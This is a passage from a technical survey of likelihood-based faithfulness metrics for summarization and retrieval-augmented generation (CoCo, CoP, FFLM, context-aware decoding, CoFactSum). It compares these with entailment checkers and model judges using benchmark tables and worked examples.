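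Here are three words from the lorry summary of the Bergen item, with invented probabilities:

| Word | With the item | With the item and the copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| shut | 0.22 | 0.93 | 1.44 |
| lorry | 0.03 | 0.90 | 3.40 |

"Lorry" has by far the largest gain, as it should. But "shut", a fair paraphrase of "closed", has almost three times the gain of "Bergen" because the model gave that wording a low probability. If the copy makes every word nearly certain, the first term is close to zero, so the gain is almost equal to the negative log likelihood given the article. CoP would then rank summaries almost exactly as BARTScore does.

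She and colleagues tested CoP on single words, using the XSum summaries in which Maynez and colleagues had marked the unsupported words. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged words that are unsupported with the share of unsupported words that are flagged. CoP scored 63.7 and plain likelihood scored 59.3. They then added a few vectors to the model's input and trained only those vectors on labelled summaries. F1 rose to 66.6 with 300 summaries and to 69.6 with 1,200.

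They also print CoCo and CoP scores for two summaries. One is faithful but clumsy, with "in the republic of Ireland" twice in a row. In the other, which is unfaithful, Uganda draws with Uganda. CoP ranks them correctly, but CoCo ranks the unfaithful summary higher, at −2.87 against −4.45. However, CoCo as Xie and colleagues defined it can't go below −1, so these values must come from a different calculation, and the example is weak evidence against the original metric.

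### FFLM's three comparisons

FFLM combines three changes in probability. Write $n$ for the number of tokens in the article $x$ and $m$ for the number in the summary $y$:

$$\Delta_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} e^{p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

$$\Delta_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{p(x_i\mid x_{<i},y)}\log\frac{p(x_i\mid x_{<i},y)}{p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}$$

$$\Delta_3=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} e^{p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}{p(y_t\mid y_{<t},y,x)}$$

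$$\text{FFLM}=\alpha\Delta_1+\beta\Delta_2+\delta\Delta_3,\qquad \alpha+\beta+\delta=1$$

$\Delta_1$ is the drop in log-likelihood when the source is empty. $\Delta_2$ measures how much the summary helps predict the article. $\Delta_3$ is CoP's comparison with the sign reversed, so a higher value means a more faithful summary.

The weight $e^p$ emphasizes likely tokens, since it is 1.03 for a token with a probability of 0.03 and 2.59 for one with a probability of 0.95. Jia and colleagues intend it, like the logarithm, to emphasize unlikely ones. Even so, dropping it lowered the Pearson correlation with human ratings by 0.1 to 3.9 points on five datasets.

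A general language model such as LLaMA works better with an empty source than a summarizer does, because it learned to predict text without a source article. But it is less suited to CoCo's masks because, unlike BART, it didn't train on text with mask symbols.

### FFLM against the ChatGPT of 2023

The SummaC benchmark combines six datasets of summaries labeled faithful or unfaithful. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries they accept and the share of unfaithful ones they catch. Random guessing would score about 50%.

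| Metric | CoGenSumm | SummEval | FRANK | Polytope | FactCC | XSumFaith | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 62.5 | 66.7 | 80.2 | 57.3 | 68.4 | 56.9 | 65.3 |
| CoP with LLaMA | 65.4 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 55.4 | 78.6 | 54.1 | 70.0 |
| FFLM | 71.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 58.9 | 73.0 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 63.3 | 76.5 | 80.9 | 56.9 | 74.7 | 64.7 | 69.5 |
| SummaC-Conv | 64.7 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 62.7 | 89.5 | 66.4 | 74.4 |

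FFLM beat ChatGPT on five of the six datasets with a seven-billion-parameter model. This was notable in 2023, but it is weak evidence about language-model judges several generations newer. FFLM also had an advantage because its three weights and cut-off were set using labelled validation examples, while ChatGPT had only a prompt. SummaC-Conv, an entailment checker trained on synthetic errors, has a higher mean than either. Its lead over FFLM depends on the FactCC dataset, whose errors may resemble those in SummaC-Conv's training data. Without FactCC, FFLM leads by 72.1 to 71.4.

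Jia and colleagues also measured agreement with human ratings, and for this they ran CoCo themselves. These are Spearman correlations, as percentages:

| Metric | FRANK, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS-CNN/DM | SummEval | FRANK, XSum | QAGS-XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 53.0 | 61.3 | 26.2 | 16.8 | 9.7 |
| CoCo, sentence mask | 54.1 | 62.0 | 35.0 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| CoCo, span mask | 50.3 | 56.0 | 35.3 | 11.8 | 26.1 |
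| CoP with BART | 51.0 | 65.3 | 22.6 | 20.8 | 25.3 |
| CoP with LLaMA | 54.5 | 67.6 | 46.4 | 23.1 | 18.1 |
| FFLM | 56.0 | 65.3 | 46.9 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 46.0 | – | 35.0 | 27.0 | – |

The first two rows compare CoCo with plain likelihood in a single study, which is rare. On the first two CNN/DailyMail sets, CoCo with the sentence mask gains about one point, consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that subtraction hardly matters there. It gains much more on SummEval. On QAGS-XSum, the span mask does much better than the sentence mask, though the sentence mask did best on that set in CoCo's original test. The best mask for XSum may depend on the scoring model, or the original ranking may have been luck.

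Switching CoP from BART to LLaMA doubled its correlation on SummEval but changed its correlations on other datasets much less. This version of SummEval includes extractive summarizers, whose summaries are mostly faithful. According to Jia and colleagues, a BART model trained on summaries favors abstractive wording, and LLaMA doesn't share that bias.

### What does the work in FFLM

$\Delta_1$, the component closest to CoCo, is weak by itself. Its Pearson correlations on the five sets range from 11.9 to 32.0, compared with 19.4 to 74.3 for $\Delta_3$. On QAGS-CNN/DM, $\Delta_3$ alone beats the full metric. Most of FFLM's success therefore comes from adding a copy of the summary, and little from removing the article. The exception is QAGS-XSum, where adding $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_3$ raises the correlation from 19.4 to 29.4, so $\Delta_1$ must carry information that $\Delta_3$ lacks.

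An analysis of error types suggests what that information is. Jia and colleagues mixed faithful summaries from FRANK with summaries containing one kind of error, then measured each component's correlation with the labels. $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ did relatively well on content that isn't in the article. $\Delta_3$ was the best component overall, and was relatively strong on wrong entities and predicates and on errors in how sentences connect, such as a pronoun with the wrong referent. This pattern matches the causal argument for CoCo, which implies that a likelihood drop should reveal invented content better than distorted facts. The samples were small, though, with 50 summaries per error type from CNN/DailyMail and 10 from XSum, redrawn ten times.

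Increasing the model from three to seven billion parameters improved FFLM on all five sets, but increasing it further to 13 billion gave mixed results.

At seven billion parameters, scoring summaries from a model's probabilities worked far better than asking the model to rate them. When the researchers asked Vicuna, a chat model of that size built on LLaMA, for ratings, its best Spearman correlation on any of the five sets was 19.8, on QAGS-CNN/DM. FFLM, which uses the probabilities, reached 67.2 on that set with the same model.

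### Long answers from retrieved documents

Faithfulness checking has since moved from news summaries towards retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and a model writes an answer from them. Mahapatra and colleagues had already adapted CoCo to such answers in 2021. They compared the CoCo score computed with the retrieved documents to the score computed with random ones.

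Mahapatra and colleagues published one worked example. For a question about why room-temperature water feels colder than the surrounding air, the random passages scored 0.147 higher than the retrieved ones. The researchers took this to confirm that the answer came from the model's own knowledge. But an answer written from memory should score near zero with either set of passages. A gap this large, in the wrong direction, suggests that something else, perhaps the masking, affected the scores. The researchers call for much more testing before anyone relies on the method.

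### Checkers in 2025 and 2026

The main public comparison of checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. Its test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, including news summaries, meeting summaries and answers written from retrieved documents. A system's score is the average of its balanced accuracies on the 11 datasets.

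MiniCheck is a family of entailment models trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) reports that a version with 770 million parameters scored 74.7% on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. A later version with seven billion parameters led the benchmark's leaderboard for a time, and *HalluGuard* (2025) lists its score as 77.4%. In *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the benchmark's maintainers attribute this version's performance to how its developers curated the training data, which a much larger model generated.

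By November 2026, the top five places among single models were held by decision models, which answer a question by choosing from a fixed list and attaching a probability, without writing any text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) combines two of them with a general frontier model under fixed rules. Hobbs and Hinson sell the resulting system.

| System | Average | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-XSum |
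|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 77.4 | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| nimble-v4-max, the best decision model | 79.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 75.0 |
| Frontier model alone, on a tenth of the claims | 79.6 | 75.0 | 76.5 |

The best averages have risen by only about two points since the larger MiniCheck model. Seo and colleagues found wrong and ambiguous labels in similar benchmarks, and such labels may partly explain the small gain.

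The clearest progress is on AggreFact-CNN, where an otherwise correct summary often contains one wrong detail. Hobbs and Hinson found 15 claims there that their system judged correctly and one of its decision models, used alone, got wrong. For eight of them, checking the summary one sentence at a time made the difference. A single verdict on a whole summary can miss a small error for much the same reason that CoCo's average does. But this dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, so the 95% interval for GauntletScore's 76.5% is wide, from 69.8% to 83.0%.

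The AUCs that Cao and colleagues measured for CoCo on AggreFact can be roughly converted to balanced accuracy. If CoCo's scores for faithful and unfaithful summaries follow bell curves of equal width, its balanced accuracy is at best about 63% on CNN/DailyMail and 57% on XSum. That is only a few points below the decision models on CNN/DailyMail, but about 20 points below them on XSum.

General language models can also check whether a document supports a claim when prompted with both. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a decision model, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development set. Astra and Jev had almost equal balanced accuracies, at 73.8% and 73.3% respectively. But Jev incorrectly classified 46 of the 198 unsupported claims as supported, while Astra did so for 28. This difference matters more than the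 similar accuracy to someone who mainly wants to stop unsupported claims.

Smaller or less specialized models do worse. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B misjudged 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, while Llama-3.1-8B misjudged up to 29%. Entailment scores can also be unreliable on technical text. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested three such scores on 51 summaries of clinical trials, and the best had a correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings of faithfulness.

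### Entailment for unfinished sentences

Standard entailment models judge complete sentences, so they don't show at which word an error begins. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge unfinished text. They count a prefix as entailed if the source would support some sensible completion of it.

In the false summary "Per Lunde found cracks", the prefix "Per Lunde" is fine because it could continue "said that repairs will take six weeks". "Per Lunde found" has no supported continuation in the Bergen item, so the error begins at "found". A likelihood score instead penalizes "Per", the word to which the model gave a low probability.

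Their one-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 78.1 for unsupported text on prefixes of edited news summaries, compared with 72.9 for the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck. On prefixes from RAGTruth, the scores were 47.6 and 33.3. Early detection remains hard. In the first third of a sentence, the model's F1 was 27.0, though the same model scored 4.9 without the training on prefixes.

### A likelihood drop beside the checkers

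Nobody appears to have compared CoCo, with its masks, against MiniCheck or a recent model judge. Bouke comes closest, measuring how much the log-likelihood drops when the source is left empty and testing this measure on the same sentences as five kinds of checker. On RAGTruth, the drop's AUC ranged from 71.7% to 74.5% across six scoring models. A classifier trained on the drop and related features reached 77.3%.

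That was better than a general entailment model and about level with MiniCheck and a similar checker, AlignScore, when those two read the retrieved text one passage at a time. MiniCheck with the full text and a 14-billion-parameter language model acting as judge were both more accurate. Adding the likelihood features improved neither.

Bouke also found that scoring each sentence separately raised the AUC by 3.3 to 7.1 points over giving every sentence in an answer the same overall score. CoCo could be adapted in the same way by averaging the drops within each sentence. (Karkehabadi and colleagues report a larger lead for likelihood over text-based checkers, but for omissions, and with local substitutes for several of the published methods.)

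A model's internal states may be better evidence than its output probabilities. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, had an open model read the source and the answer once, then trained a simple classifier on its internal states. Asking the same model for a verdict gave an AUC at least 16.6 points lower than the classifier's for all four models tested. Like CoCo, the method works on text from a closed system. *LUMINA* (2025) is closer to CoCo in that it treats an answer as suspect when the answer depends much more on the model's own knowledge than on the documents.

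### Access, cost and explanation

Likelihood metrics need token probabilities, which the strongest models often don't provide. When Do Rosario and Atef requested them from GPT-6 Astra, its interface rejected the request. Such a model can serve as a judge but not as CoCo's scoring model. Likelihood metrics therefore mostly have to use open models, while judges can use the best model available.

Low cost used to be a strong argument for likelihood scores. Bouke estimates that the two-run score, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, needs about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation, largely because the judge is about nine times as large. But decision models have become very cheap too. Do Rosario and Atef estimate that checking a thousand claims costs about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra.

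CoCo has an advantage on long documents because its two runs cover every word of the summary, while a checker that works sentence by sentence may have to process the document again each time. But the document still has to fit into the scoring model. Karkehabadi and colleagues, for example, used only 3,500 characters of each meeting. Checkers also lose accuracy as sources get longer. In Hobbs and Hinson's tests, the accuracy of the two decision models fell from about 80% on documents under 200 words to 74–75% on those of 800 words or more.

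CoCo's drops in probability point to individual words without extra computation, though a small drop may just mean the word was easy to guess. Model judges can be poor at locating errors even when they detect them. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges on chains of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 94.7% of the errors but identified the exact step only 55.8% of the time. It also raised false alarms on 29.6% of the chains without a planted error.

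A low CoCo score comes with no reason that a reader could check. Removing one retrieved passage at a time, as Bouke does, at least identifies the passage that a sentence seems to depend on most, but with five passages this takes seven runs instead of two. Some newer checkers aim to explain their verdicts more fully. *InFi-Check* (2026) trains models to label the kind of error, and GauntletScore stores the answers and source passages behind each verdict.

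### Turning a score into a probability

Scores are calibrated if they match the observed frequency of faithful summaries, so about 80% of summaries that score 0.8 should be faithful. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) describes checkers whose scores are meant to express this kind of confidence. A CoCo score is instead an average difference between probabilities, so the lorry summary's 0.26 doesn't mean that the summary has a 26% chance of being faithful.

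Isotonic regression is one way to use labelled examples to convert scores into probabilities that summaries are faithful. It fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. Suppose four summaries score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and only the second and fourth are faithful. The second scores lower than the unfaithful third, so the method averages their labels and assigns the four scores probabilities of 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. A real application would need many more examples.

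A single calibration curve can't fix CoCo's low AUC on BUMP, because the correction would have to differ between articles. *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization* (Liu, Brahma and Henao, 2026) groups similar pairs of documents and summaries and fits a separate curve for each group, which might supply some of that correction. However, it calibrates against the scores of other automatic metrics. Using the method to make CoCo predict faithfulness would require human labels, and with enough of those it may be simpler to train a checker.

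### Whether to keep it as a second signal

A second signal is useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, do Rosario and Atef found that Jev and GPT-6 Astra disagreed on 15% of claims even though they were equally accurate. A likelihood drop should differ even more in its mistakes, because the scoring model never has to judge whether a claim is true. But in Bouke's test it added nothing to the two best checkers, which is the strongest evidence against using it alongside them.

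The likelihood drop could instead be used to choose which claims go to an expensive judge. Do Rosario and Atef tried this kind of selection with Jev's own probabilities, accepting its confident verdicts and sending the rest to Astra. The combination reached 74.1% at $2.92 per thousand claims, compared with 73.8% at $8.93 for Astra alone. But sending Astra the same share of claims chosen at random did as well, and the combination accepted more unsupported claims than Astra did. A likelihood drop would have to identify doubtful claims better than Jev's probabilities did.

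The case for keeping CoCo is stronger when choosing between close versions of one summary. A checker may accept both, while CoCo ordered most of the pairs in BUMP correctly. But plain likelihood did even better with only one run, so even there CoCo's subtraction has yet to justify the extra computation.

The drop needs no labels, so it may also help in fields that lack enough labelled text to train a checker. This advantage has shrunk since 2021 because a ready-made MiniCheck with 770 million parameters can now run on the same kind of machine as CoCo's scoring model.

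## Training and decoding with the likelihood drop

A summarizer can also use the likelihood drop in training, to decide which words to learn from, or in generation, to decide which word to write next. This gives another test of the signal. If summarizers pushed towards larger drops become more faithful by measures that don't involve the drop, the drop must carry information about faithfulness.

### Choosing which words to learn from

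In ordinary training, a summarizer learns to reproduce every word of the reference summary, including words the article doesn't support. An existing method, loss truncation, makes training ignore some of these unsupported words. A word's loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely words have high losses. If a word still has a high loss after several passes over the data, the method treats it as noise.

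Cao and colleagues argue that loss is a poor guide to which words are unsupported. In their Scottish Labour example, the unsupported "Kezia" had a loss of only 0.08, while the faithful "make" had a loss of 1.78, so loss truncation would discard "make" first. The MUFASSA drops rank the two words correctly.

Their version of loss truncation therefore uses the drop:

1. Train BART in the ordinary way for three passes over the data.
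2. For each reference summary after that, compute every token's MUFASSA drop, using the model in training for the full-article probability.
3. Compare each drop with a record of earlier ones, and ignore the loss of any token below a chosen percentile.

Write $d_t$ for the drop of the token at position $t$ and $Q_c$ for the $c$-th percentile of past drops. The training loss is then

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[d_t>Q_c]\,\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

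On XSum, the best setting was $c=50$, so about half of the tokens taught the model nothing directly.

An ignored token still affects training because the decoder receives it as context for the next word. A model trained only on examples where "Dugdale has said" follows "Kezia" may still generate "Kezia" first. Word truncation deletes the suspect word from both the decoder's input and its target, then trains on the shortened text, "Scottish Labour leader Dugdale has said". The paper's diagram shortens "A 90-year-old man" to "A man", but in the experiments Cao and colleagues deleted only proper nouns, to keep the summaries coherent.

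### Ratings on 80 XSum articles

Three annotators rated each system's summaries of 80 XSum articles on a scale of 1 to 5. Coverage here means how much of the article's important information a summary includes.

| Training method | Faithfulness | Coverage | ROUGE-L | Summary words found in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 3.32 | 3.22 | 37.19 | 75.7% |
| Loss truncation, using the loss | 3.41 | 3.17 | 34.60 | 78.8% |
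| Loss truncation, using MUFASSA | 3.45 | 3.21 | 33.77 | 78.0% |
| Word truncation, using MUFASSA | 3.59 | 3.35 | 34.66 | 76.8% |

Word truncation improved faithfulness by 0.27 points over ordinary BART, the only gain in faithfulness that the paper marks as statistically significant. Copying doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the share of words taken from the article rose by only about one percentage point. Raters didn't find the summaries less informative, either. But a 4 on this scale means that something in the summary lacks support, so many errors remain at an average of 3.59.

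How much of the gain comes from the likelihood drop is much less certain. In loss truncation, replacing the loss with the drop raised the rating by 0.04, which is too little to mean much with 80 articles. The larger increase, from 3.45 to 3.59, came from deleting words. Cao and colleagues didn't try choosing those words by their loss, which might have worked nearly as well.

ROUGE-L falls by 2.5 points on XSum. Some of this decrease may be harmless, since XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported details, and a summarizer that stops inventing details will match them less closely. The size of the decrease also depends partly on the percentile Cao and colleagues chose, which had the best score from SummaC, an entailment checker, among settings that kept ROUGE-1 at 42 or more.

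That choice makes SummaC a less independent measure of the results, and word truncation looks best on SummaC. On CNN/DailyMail, word truncation raised the SummaC score from 80.5 to 83.0, but it raised the score from QuestEval, a question-answering checker, by only 0.3. The average copied passage also grew from 20.8 to 24.6 words, which could explain much of the SummaC gain. The human ratings can't test this explanation because they cover only XSum.

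In one of the paper's examples, a summary improves by saying less. A rugby article reports that Hallam Amos needs shoulder surgery and hopes to return in February. Ordinary BART wrote that he would miss the Six Nations, which the article doesn't mention. Loss truncation with MUFASSA instead invented the claim that he was out for the rest of the season. The word-truncation model wrote only that Keelan Giles was in line to replace the injured Amos. A summarizer should leave out guesses, but doing so is a different skill from reporting details correctly.

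### CoFactSum subtracts while it writes

Dong and colleagues apply the subtraction during generation in a system called CoFactSum, and Ling, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Factual Consistency in Text Summarization via Counterfactual Debiasing*, published a later version of the work. Yuexiang Xie, the first author of the CoCo paper, is an author of both. The summarizer is PEGASUS. At each step, CoFactSum gives every candidate word the score

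$$p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-s_t\big[\alpha\,p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x'_t)+\beta\,p_c(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\big]$$

The first subtracted term comes from explicit masking. PEGASUS receives a copy of the article, $x'_t$, that hides the tokens with the most attention at that step. This copy hides half of all tokens on CNN/DailyMail and a tenth on XSum.

The second subtracted term, $p_c$, comes from a counterfactual decoder, which is trained to make the kind of prediction the system should avoid. Training rewards the decoder for predicting the reference summary from the parts of the article that get little attention, and penalizes it for predicting the summary from the important parts. During generation, the decoder reads the whole article, and its probabilities estimate those that the language prior and irrelevant passages would produce.

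A separate predictor, trained on unfaithful summaries, sets $s_t$ between 0 and 1 according to how likely an error seems at that step.

CoFactSum subtracts far less than CoCo does. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.15 on XSum, and 0.05 and 0.01 on CNN/DailyMail. Suppose PEGASUS gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.42 and "Bergen" 0.40, and masking lowers these to 0.38 and 0.02. With $s_t=1$, $\alpha=0.15$ and no second term, "Oslo" scores 0.363 and "Bergen" 0.397, so CoFactSum picks "Bergen" instead. If "Oslo" had started at 0.60, it would still have scored higher. Dong and colleagues found that as the weights increase, ROUGE-L falls steadily, while faithfulness rises and then falls.

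Three annotators compared CoFactSum's summaries with those of ordinary PEGASUS on 100 samples from the two datasets. On XSum, they judged CoFactSum more faithful in 29.3% of comparisons and less faithful in 8.7%. On CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 17.3% and 2.0%. They also judged CoFactSum more informative in 22.0% of comparisons on XSum and less informative in 12.3%, while the two systems were about even on CNN/DailyMail. These are the most favourable human results for any use of the subtraction in generation discussed here.

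It is less clear that the likelihood drop caused the improvement. Dong and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested the rest on 3,000 XSum articles. QAGS is the question-answering checker, and the triple score compares subject–relation–object facts in the summary and the article.

| Version | QAGS | Triple score | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PEGASUS | 21.29 | 3.77 | 39.06 |
| Masking and error predictor | 21.68 | 4.36 | 38.50 |
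| Counterfactual decoder and error predictor | 22.95 | 7.70 | 37.89 |
| Full CoFactSum | 23.44 | 8.96 | 37.23 |

The version closest to CoCo, in the second row, barely improves on PEGASUS. Most of the gain comes from the specially trained decoder. When Dong and colleagues instead used fixed masks in both components, hiding every sentence that contained a relevant name, QAGS fell to 20.51, below ordinary PEGASUS. Whole-sentence masks, which are preferred for CoCo, therefore seem a poor choice for generation, at least by this measure.

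CoFactSum can also avoid errors by being vague. For an article about illegal workers at four takeaways, PEGASUS's summary included an invented figure, "more than 100 workers", and placed the takeaways in Cardiff. CoFactSum's summary described an operation against illegal immigrants in "the takeaway food industry" and gave no number or city.

### Context-aware decoding

A simpler method needs no masks, attention weights or extra training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run a language model twice at each step, once with the source and once with only the instruction or question. They call the method context-aware decoding. Write $x$ for the source and $q$ for the instruction or question. The method chooses the next token from the distribution

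$$\tilde p(y_t)\;\propto\; p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,q)\left[\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,q)}{p(y_t\mid y_{<t},q)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

The logarithm of the fraction in brackets is the log ratio with an empty source, so the method boosts words in proportion to their dependence on the source. In terms of the model's raw scores before they become probabilities (logits), the same rule is

$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,q)-\alpha\,\text{logit}(y_t\mid y_{<t},q)\big]$$

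With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary generation. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions whose source contradicts the model's memory.

In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers "Two" when asked how many there have been. The probabilities here are invented, with only two possible answers:

| Answer | With the document | Without it | Adjusted, $\alpha=0.5$ | Adjusted, $\alpha=1$ |
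|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Three | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

For $\alpha=1$, "Three" gets $0.45\times0.45/0.10=2.03$ and "Two" gets $0.55\times0.55/0.90=0.34$. Dividing each by their sum gives the last column.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and the method improved all eight on both datasets by every automatic measure used. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on FactKB, an automatic factuality checker, rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. Its ROUGE-L scores rose as well. The method helped most on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages have the true answer replaced with a false one. The same model's share of answers matching the passage rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on that set.

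Harary and colleagues later tested the method on summaries from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. MiniCheck, which doesn't use the likelihood drop, estimated the share of sentences that the article supports:

| Generation method | MiniCheck, XSum | ROUGE-L, XSum | MiniCheck, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7 | 14.4 | 71.7 | 18.9 |
| Context-aware | 70.1 | 12.4 | 75.5 | 20.4 |
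| Guided by entailment | 74.8 | 13.6 | 79.2 | 19.8 |

With 2,500 articles in each dataset, the gains of 3.4 and 3.8 points are too large to be chance. GPT-4.1, as a second judge, also preferred the context-aware summaries. These results, from researchers promoting a rival method, are good evidence that contrasting two runs helps show whether the source supports a summary.

The rival method, in the last row, penalizes a word when the PrefixNLI model rates the text so far as unlikely to be supported by the source. Its lead may be smaller than it appears in the table, since MiniCheck is also an entailment model. GPT-4.1's scores for the two methods were much closer, at 3.13 and 3.05 on XSum. But the rival was also 2.7 times faster on XSum, and simply using a three-billion-parameter Llama with ordinary generation gave a MiniCheck score of 76.2 on that dataset.

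### Does it work by copying?

Both MiniCheck and FactKB could reward summaries for staying close to the article's wording. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of rewarding wording alone. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every token that appears in the source, regardless of how the word is used. The simplest version never runs the model without the source.

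That version scored higher than context-aware decoding on FactKB in five of six comparisons across three models and two datasets. The differences were small on CNN/DailyMail and large on XSum, where Llama 3 scored 66.3 with the bonus and 45.8 with context-aware decoding. All three models had slightly lower ROUGE-L on XSum with the bonus.

So a method can raise FactKB scores a lot without detecting whether the source supports a claim. Rewarding words that appear in the source would favour "Lunde" as much as "Dahl" in a sentence about who found the cracks. The FactKB results are therefore weaker evidence than the size of the gains suggests, though this doesn't prove that context-aware decoding works by copying. Human ratings of summaries that copy similar amounts from the source would be more informative.

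### When the model already knows the answer

In the original tests, context-aware decoding lowered the larger FLAN-T5 model's accuracy from 85.5% to 82.5% on ordinary questions, whose passages contained the true answer. Shi and colleagues attributed the drop to the model's earlier training on the dataset these questions came from. Later work found that other models also lost accuracy on such questions.

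*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly answered "Michael Gambon" both without a passage and with one that named him, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to "Richard Harris".

The formula can produce this result. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.95 without the passage and 0.80 with it, and a wrong one has 0.05 and 0.20. With $\alpha=1$, the right answer gets $0.80^2/0.95=0.67$ and the wrong one gets $0.20^2/0.05=0.80$. The wrong answer scores higher even though the model, given the passage, considers the right answer four times as likely. CoCo's subtraction has the same weakness.

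Tao and Agrawal's remedy is a system that chooses at each token whether to trust the run with the passage or the run without it, and contrasts the two only when neither choice is safe. It used the contrast for 1% to 2% of tokens. In a small test with 100 questions of each of four kinds, removing the contrast left the score unchanged on three kinds and raised it by one point on the fourth.

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured the trade-off on six models with up to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points where the passage contradicted the model's memory but lost 2.1 on ordinary passages. On those ordinary passages, it made 7.1% of the previously correct answers wrong. Doubling the strength increased the loss on ordinary passages to 7.7 points. News articles seldom contradict a model's memory, so the results on ordinary passages are probably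 the better guide to summarization.

One problem is that removing the passage also changes the instruction, which can no longer include the words "using the passage". When Lee and colleagues kept the instruction and substituted a passage from another example, log probability fell by a median of 85% as much as when they removed the passage. Most of the drop with an empty source therefore reflects the missing text, but some comes from the altered prompt. Their method contrasts the passage and the instruction separately, with a weaker setting for the passage. It gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones.

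### Grading a method with its own signal

Ling and colleagues use CoCo as one of the measures in their 2025 paper on CoFactSum. CoFactSum raises the CoCo score from 47.5 to 49.9 on CNN/DailyMail and from 15.1 to 16.1 on XSum. But CoFactSum chooses words by subtracting a probability computed from a masked source, and CoCo scores words by subtracting a different masked-source probability, so some increase was to be expected even if the summaries were no more faithful. Ling and colleagues include the CoCo score in their overall average.

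A system that aims for a larger drop can achieve it without making its summary better supported by the article. It could copy rare phrases, avoid correct but predictable words, or pick the wrong name from the article, as with "Per Lunde". The human raters of MUFASSA and CoFactSum judged overall faithfulness, so we can't tell from their ratings whether swapped names became more common as invented details became rarer.

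Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, go furthest in using a drop as both target and test. Their subject is the reasoning that a language model writes out before an answer, and whether the answer depends on it. They call this faithfulness as well, though it has nothing to do with a source document. LIFT replaces one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact from a similar field, lets the model continue from there, and measures

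$$\log p(a\mid q,r)-\log p(a\mid q,r')$$

where $a$ is the original answer, $q$ the question, $r$ the original reasoning and $r'$ the altered version. If the answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the drop is 1.1. LIFT then trains the model on altered reasoning with drops between 0.5 and 8, giving more weight to larger ones. It trains only on the text after the replaced step, so that the model doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts.

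The average likelihood drop rose for all three models on all three sets of questions. For Mistral-7B, it went from 1.16 to 1.71 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 0.07 to 0.72 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 50% to 41% on GSM8K and rose from 77% to 84% on StrategyQA, and the intervals they report don't overlap on either set.

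They also tried two other tests, one that keeps the later steps fixed and one that cuts the reasoning short. Scores on both improved, but both tests also measure a drop in the answer's log probability. A larger drop isn't always an improvement. Swaroop and colleagues exclude drops below 0.5 because in those cases the model typically ignored the irrelevant fact or corrected itself. A model that learned to stop correcting itself would therefore score higher on their main test.
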